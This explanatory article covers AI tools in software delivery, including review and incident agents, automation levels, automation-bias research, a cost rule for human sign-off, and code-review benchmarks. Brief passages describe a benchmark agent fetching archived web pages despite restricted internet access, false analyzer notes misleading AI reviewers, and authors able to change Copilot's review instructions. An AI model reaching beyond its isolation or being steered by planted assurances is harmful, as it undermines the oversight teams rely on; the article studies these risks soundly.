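# AI assistance in software delivery planning, code review and reliability decisions

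## How software is planned, reviewed and kept running, and where AI enters

Software delivery is the work of turning a request for new behaviour into code that runs reliably for its users. It includes planning, programming, review, testing, release and the repair of failures in the running system. Teams that run online services usually release many small changes rather than one large version a year. For each change, somebody has to judge how long the work will take, how risky it is, whether the code is correct and whether it should ship. If something breaks, somebody has to work out what failed and which repair to try. Tools built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now offer answers to all of these questions, and some also act on them. How much a team can safely hand over depends on how good the answers are and on how using the tools affects the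 people who have to check them.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose a team that runs an online shop wants its checkout page to accept gift cards. Someone writes the request as a user story, a sentence or two on who needs what and why, and the team estimates the work. Many teams estimate in story points, which measure the size of a piece of work relative to the team's other work. A five-point item should be bigger than a three-point one, but points aren't comparable between teams. The estimate determines what goes into the next few weeks' schedule and what the team promises the rest of the company. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at Microsoft, some of whom would have AI create user stories from requirements and organise work items. A language model can also propose an estimate from the item's text and the record of similar items.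 It will miss anything nobody wrote down, such as the fact that the only engineer who understands the tax calculation is about to go on leave.

A programmer then writes the code, or directs a coding agent (an AI program that edits files and runs commands) to write it. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and other Google engineers who keep the company's services running, describes organisations that aim for up to four times the productivity this way, though this is a target rather than a measured result. Pursuing it strains every later step, because the number of people who can review code does not quadruple along with the amount of code.

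The author submits the result as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before it joins the shared codebase. Before they do, a continuous integration service builds the program and runs its tests, and static analysis tools search the code for known patterns of error. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how such checks went from optional to mandatory. AI tools also draft the pull request's description and recommend reviewers. People judge the risk of the change, and its size is a poor guide to that risk. A ten-line change to the payment code has a far larger blast radius, meaning how much of a system or how many users a faulty change can harm, than a ten-line change to the colour of a button.

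Next somebody has to decide whether the code is correct. A colleague reads the change, and often so does a review agent, an AI system that reads a pull request, may search the rest of the code, and writes review comments. The code-hosting platform GitHub says its assistant, Copilot, usually finishes a review in under 30 seconds. Copilot's comments often include a suggested correction, which the author can apply with a few clicks or pass to another agent. By default, Copilot only comments, and its review does not count toward the approvals a team requires before merging. Since 1 September 2026, administrators can let Copilot's approval count, for all files or only for chosen file paths, through a preview feature announced in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). New commits cancel that approval.

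Copilot's set-up affects who controls a review. According to GitHub, when a person asks Copilot to write a pull request, that person's own approval does not count toward the required approvals, so somebody else has to approve it. Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the change under review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets an author change the instructions Copilot will follow when reviewing that same pull request.

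Testing continues after review, on the team's combined code. AI tools can write the tests as well as the code. If one agent writes both, it can misread the request the same way in each, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore propose strictly isolating the agent that writes the code from any agent that defines the tests or reviews the output.

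The team then decides whether to release the change, rarely to everyone at once. A staged release might offer gift cards to one customer in a hundred, then to one in ten, while the team compares error rates. A feature flag, which is a configuration switch, lets the team turn the feature off without another release. Software can monitor the error rates and widen or halt the release automatically. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this automation to become necessary because the usual waiting times between stages would become bottlenecks. One measure of delivery performance is delivery instability, which is how often released changes fail or need unplanned rework.

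Once the feature is live, the team monitors it through metrics, logs, and alerts that fire when a number crosses a threshold. *AI in SRE*, a shorter Google article by Malesevic and Heiser, describes agents that alert on unusual behaviour instead of a fixed threshold, and that use customer feedback as well as the service's own signals.

If gift-card payments start to fail, for example, the simplest repair is a rollback, which returns the system to the last version that worked. But when dozens of other changes have gone in since then, a rollback also removes their bug fixes and security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. They recommend feature flags and the "fix-forward", in which AI generates and deploys a small patch. Somebody has to choose among these repairs under time pressure, and a fix-forward adds newly written code to a system that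 is already failing.

### What code review is for

Code review began mainly as a way to catch defects. The inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976 were formal meetings with assigned roles and checklists. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) defines modern review as informal and lightweight, and author and reviewer need not work at the same time. If review existed only to catch defects, whether a tool could replace a reviewer would depend on how the two compare on recall, the share of known defects found, and precision, the share of findings that are real defects.

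Code review has also come to serve more purposes. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* described why developers and managers at Microsoft review code. Finding defects was the top reason, but there were several others. Reviewers make working code more readable and consistent. They also propose better designs when, for example, they notice that the gift-card code repeats what the refund code already does. The author learns the team's conventions, and the reviewer learns what the new code is for. Review keeps the team aware of changes, so nobody can alter the system in secret. It also means that more than one person knows each part of the codebase, which helps when the expert on the tax calculation is away.

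Code review also makes engineers accountable. *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) treats it as a control mechanism that leads engineers to work to the standard their peers expect. Colleagues are accountable to each other, but *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) suggests that an engineer with an AI reviewer is accountable only to their own professional conscience. Code written by AI is difficult to review for a different reason. Reviewers can learn where a particular colleague tends to make mistakes, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* points out that a language model's competence is uneven and varies from one run to the next.

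*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human review, and stresses that human reviewers are unreliable at finding deep defects. That unreliability weakens the case for using review to catch bugs much more than the case for using it to help a team understand its own system. A team that drops review will have to get that understanding some other way.

### The engineer on call

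When a live system fails, the alert goes to the on-call engineer, who must be reachable for a set shift, sometimes at night. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter in the first edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* (Google has since rewritten the book), gives typical response times of five minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The five-minute limit is short because a service with a promised availability of 99.99%, for example, can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter.

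The engineer first works out how bad the failure is and whom it affects. The next step is mitigation, which means stopping the harm, for example by diverting traffic or rolling back. Root cause analysis, which looks for the fault behind the symptoms, may have to wait until the service works again. Known kinds of failure may have a runbook, a written procedure for diagnosing and repairing them. If the problem is too much for one person, the engineer escalates it, often to the developers who built the service. After a significant incident, the team writes a postmortem, an account of what happened that avoids blaming individuals. Google defines an incident as all the events and alerts that share a root cause and belong in the same postmortem, and estimates that each incident takes about six hours of work. Many teams measure the time from an incident's opening to its resolution and report the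 average as mean time to resolve (MTTR).

Acting in a hurry is also risky. Google gives the example of an alert that fires for the fourth time in a week, after an outside system caused the first three. The engineer is strongly tempted to assume the same cause again.

AI systems called incident agents now do part of this work. They read logs, metrics and documentation to diagnose a failure, and sometimes repair it. *Working with DevOps Agent* describes a product from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that starts investigating when a monitoring tool or ticket reports an incident, then names a root cause and proposes a plan. At Google, one system takes about two minutes to gather context before an alert reaches a person, and others draft postmortems and revise runbooks.

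Google's own publications differ on whether engineers should deliberately maintain their hands-on skills. *Being On-Call* warns that people who rarely deal with live systems discover the gaps in their knowledge only when an incident occurs. It recommends that everyone be on call at least once or twice a quarter and also take part in drills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially and say engineers should design the guardrails for agents instead. Neither text measures how quickly these skills fade, or whether people can design good guardrails against failures they have never handled.

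### Five levels of automation

Teams can use AI for a review or a repair in very different ways. Choudhuri and colleagues sort these arrangements into five levels according to who decides and who acts, using a scale they adapted from the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris.

| Level | Person | AI | A review task | An incident task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides and acts | No role | A colleague reads the gift-card change unaided | The engineer searches the logs and rolls back the release |
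| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | An agent comments; a colleague weighs the comments and makes any corrections | An agent names a likely cause; the engineer checks it and makes the repair |
| 3. Consensual | Must approve first | Acts after sign-off | An agent writes a correction, which merges only after a person approves it | An agent prepares a rollback and waits for the engineer's approval |
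| 4. Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts | An agent's approval is enough to merge; a colleague can block or undo it | An agent rolls back at once and notifies the engineer, who can reverse it |
| 5. Full automation | No part | Decides and acts | An agent approves and merges, and nobody looks | An agent diagnoses, repairs and closes the incident alone |

Choudhuri and colleagues mark two boundaries on the scale. At the action boundary, between levels 2 and 3, AI moves from advising to producing the work. At the decision-making boundary, between levels 3 and 4, sign-off stops being compulsory. Sign-off here means a named person's required approval before a change or action takes effect, so a Copilot approval does not count as sign-off, even when it satisfies a repository's rule.

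Commercial products have recently begun to cross both lines. According to Takayama's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026), AWS's agent could only read from a customer's systems until an update on 25 August 2026 allowed it to change them. GitHub's preview of counted approvals followed a week later. Customers of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can choose between two modes, according to the company's *Run Modes*. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Autonomous mode could be level 4 or level 5, depending on whether anyone reads the report in time to undo the action.

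A single tool can also sit at several levels. Google's AI Operator needs a person's approval for critical operations but repairs minor incidents without it. A separate control system runs safety checks on each proposed action and, if the risk looks high, sends even a normally automatic action to an engineer for approval. (Google numbers its levels from zero, so its "L2" is roughly level 3 here.) The danger depends on the agent's access as well as its level. Microsoft separates the approval workflow, which governs whether the agent needs approval, from permissions, which govern what it can reach. If the approver makes a mistake, an agent that needs approval but can reach every database could do far more damage than one that acts alone on a single test server.

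### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory predicts where problems should appear, but not how often they occur in software teams. One example is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or miss problems it did not flag, because of too little checking. Benchmarks can measure rates such as recall because they run a tool on cases with known answers. However, those cases may be tidier than a team's real work, and testing the tool alone does not show how it might mislead a reviewer. Controlled experiments include people, and random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the AI, but the tasks are usually too short for skills to fade.

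Records from deployed tools cover real work over months. They can distinguish silent approvals, where a person approves a pull request without a written comment, from substantive reviews, which include at least one comment. They cannot show whether the silent approver read the code, and teams that adopt a tool early may differ from other teams in ways that logs don't capture. Surveys, such as those by DORA (Google's DevOps Research and Assessment programme), measure what people believe and intend. But people can misjudge their own speed and vigilance, and a survey taken at a single moment can show associations but not causes, as Choudhuri and colleagues say of theirs. Incident reports can show in detail how a particular safeguard failed, but they give little evidence of how often safeguards fail, because teams don't write postmortems for changes that went well.

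## What theory predicts about people who check automated work

The main theories about checking automated work predate language models, and psychologists developed them largely by studying people who supervised industrial plants and aircraft. They start from the observation that automation often changes a person's role in a task and seldom eliminates it. The new role may be harder than the original one.

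### What remains for the person to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a contradiction in how engineers designed industrial control systems. The designer considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible, but leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

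Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored for years may have become a novice again. Diagnostic knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn it mainly by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were "riding on their skills" and that later operators would lack those skills.

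An operator who takes over also needs to know what the system has just been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An on-call engineer with five minutes to respond to an alert has to act with much less knowledge of the system's recent behavior.

Bainbridge also cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A compulsory review checklist could fail the same way. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has automated a decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, since even an attentive monitor then has no sound basis for rejecting the computer's answer.

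Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For instance, an incident agent that restarts a leaking program every night would prevent alerts while the leak got worse.

Bainbridge's remedies include having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. Her argument supports Google's on-call drills over the proposal by Papapanagiotou and colleagues that engineers design guardrails instead. Engineers can make mistakes when they design guardrails, and Bainbridge counted designers' errors as a major source of operating problems.

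The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that a human operator monitors. Her argument fits incidents more closely than code review. The operators she described had to deal with a process that kept changing, and she thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. A pull request doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can run the code or come back to it later. That advantage shrinks as AI-written changes pile up and the reviewer has less time for each one.

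### Losing track of a process

Endsley and Kiris tested one part of this argument directly in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what a system is doing and where it is heading, went together with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing: people who receive an answer don't work through the situation as they would to produce one. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

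Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) separated carrying out a task from deciding what to do. Automating the execution improved performance in normal operation but harmed recovery when the automation failed. On this account, an on-call engineer who has spent a year approving rollbacks that an agent prepares and executes would be slower to perform one by hand when the agent breaks. The harm to recovery starts at level 3 on Choudhuri and colleagues' scale, even though sign-off is still compulsory at that level.

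### Trusting too much and too little

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people involved, whose role then becomes a by-product of the technology. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

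False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 code changes are defective, and a review agent flags 35 of them along with a tenth of the 950 sound changes. It raises 130 flags, of which 27% are right. If the team improves until only ten changes in 1,000 are defective, the same agent raises seven correct flags and 99 false ones, and its precision drops below 7%. Its users then have more reason to stop reading its comments, even though the agent is no worse than before. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), cite earlier work in which a person with an alarm system did better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low.

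Reviewers face the opposite temptation with changes that the agent does not flag. In the original example, 15 of these 870 changes are defective, about one in 58. A reviewer who reads them less carefully will usually miss nothing, and each approval that causes no trouble makes the next careful reading seem less necessary.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

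Suppose a review agent comments that a balance check in the online shop's new gift-card code is redundant and offers to delete it. The reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting, although a nearby test shows why the check is there. If the agent misses that two simultaneous purchases can spend the same card twice, and the reviewer approves the code because the agent found nothing, the reviewer makes an error of omission.

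An engineer would make an error of commission by rolling back the release that an agent blames for an incident, even though the graphs show that payments began to fail an hour before that release went out. If the agent's summary doesn't mention that the shop charged some customers twice, the engineer might restore payments and close the incident without noticing, which would be an error of omission.

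Skitka measured both errors in 80 students, who worked through a simulated flying task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. On six occasions the aid gave no warning of a real event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

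These students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet many deferred to it anyway. That fits an objection to the term "over-reliance" that Alberdi and colleagues (2009) raise in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* They argue that several mechanisms can produce the same error, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, address only some of them. For example, a reviewer with 20 minutes may spend them all on the lines the agent flagged without holding any particular opinion of the agent. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, also explains these failures through attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and it affects experts as well as beginners.

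Neither adding another checker nor making the checker answerable for the result worked well in studies of flight crews published in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. That makes sense, because people can learn to question an instruction from the automation, but they get no instruction when it misses a problem.

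Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots more accountable for their performance, but the attempt had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. These results are a reason to doubt that requiring a second approval, or attaching a name to the first, will by itself make anybody on a software team read the code.

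### When sign-off is worth its cost

A team can use a simple calculation to work out how much a distracted or deferential reviewer is worth, which none of these theories measures. Suppose the team already uses a review agent and is deciding whether to also require a person's sign-off. Let *d* be the chance that a change is defective, *m* the agent's miss rate, *m'* the miss rate when a person also reviews, *L* the loss from a defect that escapes, and *c* the cost of the human review.

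Without sign-off, the expected loss per change is *dmL*. With sign-off, it falls to *dm'L*, but the team also pays *c*. Sign-off therefore pays when

*d*(*m* − *m'*)*L* > *c*.

The numbers in this example are invented, although benchmarks offer some measured miss rates for real agents. Suppose 5% of changes are defective (*d* = 0.05), the agent misses 30% of defects (*m* = 0.30), and a human review costs $50. A reviewer who works independently catches half of what the agent missed, so the combined miss rate *m'* is 0.15. Sign-off then pays if an escaped defect costs more than 50 / (0.05 × (0.30 − 0.15)), or $6,667. A deferential reviewer catches only a tenth of what the agent missed, so *m'* is 0.27 and the threshold rises to $33,333.

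These thresholds also equal the review cost per extra defect caught. Over 1,000 changes, the team spends $50,000 on review, and 15 defects get past the agent. The independent reviewer catches seven or eight of them, and the deferential reviewer catches one or two.

It would be a mistake to read the higher threshold as permission to drop the reviewer and trust the agent. Suppose an escaped defect costs $20,000:

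| Arrangement | Expected loss per change | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Agent and deferential reviewer | $270 | $50 | $320 |
| Agent and independent reviewer | $150 | $50 | $200 |

Removing the deferential reviewer saves $20 a change, but getting that reviewer to work independently saves $120. Deferential sign-off is weak protection by this calculation, but the agent alone still leaves the team with an expected loss of $300 on every change. The rule also doesn't include a comparison of either arrangement with keeping the AI out of that part of the work.

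The same rule applies to an incident agent that asks for approval before it acts. Here *d* is the chance that its proposed repair would do harm, and *m* is the chance that its own safety checks would miss a harmful repair. The largest part of *c* is now the cost of delay. If an outage costs $1,000 a minute and approval takes five minutes, that delay costs $5,000. With the other numbers unchanged, even an independent approver is worth the wait only when a bad repair would cost more than about $667,000. Few failed rollbacks cost that much, but deleting a customer database might.

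### When the reviewer and the agent miss the same defects

A reviewer's overall record is not enough to determine how many of an agent's missed defects that reviewer will catch. Suppose there are 100 defects, the agent misses 30, and a reviewer working alone would miss 50. If their misses are unrelated, 15 defects get past both. But the defects that are hard for the agent may also be hard for the reviewer, and 27 could get past both. The reviewer still finds 50 defects, but the agent had already found 47 of them. The team then gets only the weak protection of the deferential reviewer, although this reviewer is no less skilled or attentive than before. In general, *m'* is the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the agent and reviewer tend to miss the same defects. In the second case, that is 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27.

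A reviewer and an agent can miss the same defect because the reviewer defers to the agent. In Skitka's experiment, people overlooked events they would otherwise have seen because the aid didn't flag them. Looking at the code before reading the agent's comments might reduce this effect, and controlled experiments provide evidence about how much reviewers defer. The reviewer and the agent can also miss the same defect because they lack the same information. If neither knows how the shop calculates tax on gift cards, reading the code first won't help, and the team needs a reviewer who does know.

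Replacing the person with a second AI system does not remove the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how well language models found security flaws in C and C++ functions when given notes from a static analysis tool, some of them fabricated. When a note falsely indicated that a missing safety check was present, detection of real flaws was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The models saw each function in isolation, so a reviewer with access to the whole codebase might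 do better. Still, three automated checkers in sequence may offer little more protection than the first alone if each accepts the previous one's assurances.

### Limits of the rule

The loss *L* is the hardest quantity to estimate, and an average from past incidents can be badly wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 in 100 escaped defects cost $1,000 and the hundredth costs $2 million. The true average is $20,990, well above the $6,667 at which independent sign-off pays for itself. But a team that has seen 50 escaped defects has about a 60% chance of never having seen an expensive one. It would then estimate *L* at $1,000 and conclude that sign-off wastes money. A team can partly correct for this by estimating *L* separately for different kinds of change, such as payment code and button colours, based on blast radius rather than past losses. The reviewer's catch rate also has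 to hold for expensive defects, since a person who catches half of the cheap ones may catch none of the expensive ones. If a single loss could bankrupt the company, an average is the wrong basis for the decision.

The rule also leaves out the benefits of review besides catching defects. If those benefits were worth $20 a change, the net cost of review would fall to $30 and the independent reviewer's threshold would fall to $4,000. The benefits are probably smaller for the deferential reviewer, because someone who hardly reads the code learns little about it.

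The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people make the agent's results worse. If a reviewer can dismiss the agent's correct warnings, *m'* may exceed *m*, and then no value of *L* justifies the sign-off. The reviewer might also accept a correction that introduces a new defect, which raises *d*.

Finally, the rule covers a single moment, while Bainbridge's argument concerns what happens over years. Bainbridge gives no rate of decline, but suppose the independent reviewer's catch rate starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, which is only a guess. After five years it is about 30%, and the threshold has risen from $6,667 to roughly $11,300. The calculation then favours less human review than it did at the start, partly because people got too little practice under the earlier arrangement. A team that reapplies the rule each year could keep delegating until no one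 is able to take over.

### The case for relying on the tool

*The End of Code Review* stresses that people miss a great deal even without automation. Under the rule, too, a person who catches little is worth little as a second check. Bainbridge herself accepted that when a decision can be fully specified, a computer makes it faster than an operator, takes more dimensions into account and applies the criteria more accurately. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), says that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low probability of system failure.

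Skitka's experiment also supports this side. Despite their errors of omission and commission, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, so they made almost a third fewer errors. But they did worse on the few events where the aid failed. If errors on such events are the most expensive, a team using an aid could make fewer errors overall and still lose more money.

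Consistency is an advantage of static analysis tools, which apply the same rule to every file. It is a weaker argument for review agents built on language models, because their results vary between runs. A consistent tool also misses the same kind of problem in every change it reads, while human reviewers with different experience will not all overlook the same thing. The case for doing without a human reviewer is therefore much stronger for checks with a fully specified answer, such as whether a change includes a plain-text password, than for deciding whether the gift-card code does what the shop wanted.

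## Benchmarks of AI code reviewers

The sign-off rule requires a miss rate for the review agent, and measured miss rates come mainly from benchmarks. The hard part of building a benchmark is deciding what counts as a known problem.

### Why human comments make a poor answer key

Many benchmarks score a tool by how closely its comments match what a human reviewer wrote about the same code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. In a change to a library for the Telegram chat service, a reviewer noticed that the code read the contents of each row in a keyboard layout before checking that the row was a list. A malformed layout, such as one with a number in place of a row, would therefore crash it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported the same crash in different words. Its comment scored 0 out of 100 on a standard measure of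 shared phrases and only 55 on a measure designed to compare meaning.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated review tools with program tests instead of comparing the wording of comments. From 1,313 human comments, they kept 234 that a language model could turn into a test that failed on the original code and passed after the pull request's author addressed the comment. A review tool comments on the pull request, a coding agent revises the code using those comments, and the test shows whether the revision resolves the human reviewer's concern. For four tools, the revised code passed between 20% and 32% of the tests. Yet when two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests, they judged 84% of them useful. The tools often raised valid issues that the human reviewer had not mentioned.

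A tool can also fail a test built from review comments if it finds the problem but suggests a different fix from the reviewer's. One reviewer wanted a database field with a 200-character limit changed to a type with no limit. Anthropic's Claude Code also noticed the limit, but failed the test because it suggested raising it to 400, which may be a worse fix.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, object to scoring AI reviewers against human comments. Some of these comments are nitpicks that code authors accept for social reasons, and the comments omit bugs that the human reviewer missed. A tool that finds one of those bugs gets no credit, and some scoring methods count the finding as a false alarm.

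### Tracing bugs to the change that introduced them

Yang and colleagues therefore built CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed by fixing them. They started with 106 popular open-source repositories in five programming languages. For bugs caught before merge, they collected 1.4 million review threads and discarded comments that were very short, written by bots or the code's author, or rejected by the author. They sampled up to 90 threads from each repository, spread across its history, and had a language model remove anything that wasn't a bug, such as remarks about naming, leaving 865 bugs.

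Bugs found after merge are harder to trace, because the later fix shows what was wrong but not which pull request caused it. Git, which stores the code's history, records which change last touched each line. Yang and colleagues looked up the lines that each fix altered or deleted, and treated the pull request responsible for the largest share of them as the likely cause. This method can pick out a pull request that only reformatted a faulty line, so a language model checked 1,168 of the pairings and kept 736. Removing badly described bugs left 689. The method also cannot trace a bug when the fix only adds lines, so it probably under-represents missing checks, such as one that would stop two simultaneous purchases from spending the same gift card.

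The public benchmark has 500 tasks of each type, from 98 repositories. The same procedure produced 800 more tasks from two very large private codebases at one company.

For each task, the agent receives an isolated copy of the repository as it stood before the change, with all later history deleted. It also gets the proposed change, its title and its description, but no hint that the change contains a bug. It then lists its findings, ranked by severity. Three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug. The main score is recall within the top five findings, because developers will read only a limited number of comments.

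Yang and colleagues checked 40 randomly chosen tasks by hand and found that 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have detected from the material provided. They also scored 40 reviews themselves and agreed with the model judges with a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence that the agents were isolated from outside information is less reassuring. They say that they restricted internet access and that an AI-assisted audit found no cheating, but they also describe a run in which an agent fetched about 25 archived web pages. The agent used the pages to test the code, as a good reviewer might, but an agent that can reach a web archive might also be able to reach the original bug report.

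### How many bugs the agents found

The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, included the known bug in its top five findings on 71.9% of the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older, scored 47.7%.

| Model | Recall, bugs caught before merge | Recall, bugs found after merge | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
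| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 | $0.13 |

Much of the improvement between the two Claude models comes with longer reviews. Opus 4.6 seldom filled its five places for findings. The gap is far smaller when only the first finding counts, at about 42% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 4.6. Opus 5 also produced roughly eight findings for each known bug it found, compared with about five for Opus 4.6. Some of the other findings may be real bugs, but CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so the number is unknown.

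Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 would together find 82.1% of the bugs, against 50% for people alone. The 50% follows from the study's design, because reviewers had caught the bugs in exactly half of the tasks. Yang and colleagues report a similar balance in the history they mined. The 82.1% depends on the assumption that reviewers who can see an agent's comments will still catch everything they caught without them. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt this.

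The same figures give a rough idea of how much people and agents tend to miss the same bugs. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 14% of the bugs in CRBugBench. In fact, both miss 18%. This is only modestly more overlap than chance would produce, so a human reviewer and an agent complement each other fairly well on these bugs.

Agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower on the private code than on the public code (probably percentage points, since Yang and colleagues write other differences that way). Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the public ones, and that difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Another possible cause is that the models saw the public projects, including their later bug fixes, during training, whereas they could not have seen the private code.

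### Which bugs agents miss

Yang and colleagues estimated how an agent's chance of finding a bug varies with each feature of the task, holding the other recorded features constant. If an agent has a 50% chance of finding a bug whose diagnosis requires looking beyond the changed lines, its chance of finding a similar bug visible in those lines is about 72%. From the same 50% starting point, the chance falls to about 37% when the change is one standard deviation longer on a logarithmic scale, and to 34% when the pull request is a bug fix rather than a new feature. When reviewing a bug fix, the agent may concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. Severe bugs are easier for agents to find, and usability bugs are harder. Programming language and repository size made no significant difference. These are associations in historical data, so splitting a large change in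 two would not necessarily raise recall by the amount these estimates suggest.

Across six leading models, agents opened the defective file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. They spent three-quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps, which sometimes helped. In one task, it installed a software kit and built a small test project to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

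Agents also accepted authors' claims too easily. In a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, the description and a code comment described behaviour that the code did not implement, and every model approved the faulty line. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the defective line as its example of correct code while checking the rest of the file. Liu and Gao found a similar weakness when they gave models false assurances about security checks. This weakness matters more when a coding agent writes both the code and the description, because the agent will describe what it meant the code to do. Yang and colleagues did not test whether withholding the description would help.

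### What better prompts and more agents add

Copilot's standard prompt includes an instruction to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues instead asked for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity. With Claude Opus 4.8, this raised recall in the top five findings by 5.8 percentage points and increased the cost by about 10%. With Opus 5, it produced 60% more findings but no gain in the top five. A prompt that improves one model's reviews can simply add more to read with another, so teams need to retest their prompts whenever they change models.

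Combining several reviews improved results less than raising the amount of reasoning. When one agent merged five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall rose by 4.7 points at about five and a half times the cost. Three reviews from the same model added 3.5 points, while three from different models added only 2.5 for a similar price. This small comparison doesn't support the idea that models from different companies will catch problems the others miss. GPT-5.6 Luna went from about 36% to 57% between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, at 23 times the cost.

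### Why CR-Bench-v2 reports only a third

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also traces bugs to the pull requests that introduced them, but the best systems tested found only about a third of the bugs. Pereira and colleagues began with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with its fix. They used a language model to discard problems that reviewers could not have detected from the change. They then traced the rest through the line history and kept only those that led back to a single pull request. That left 174 tasks, 63 of them from the web framework Django.

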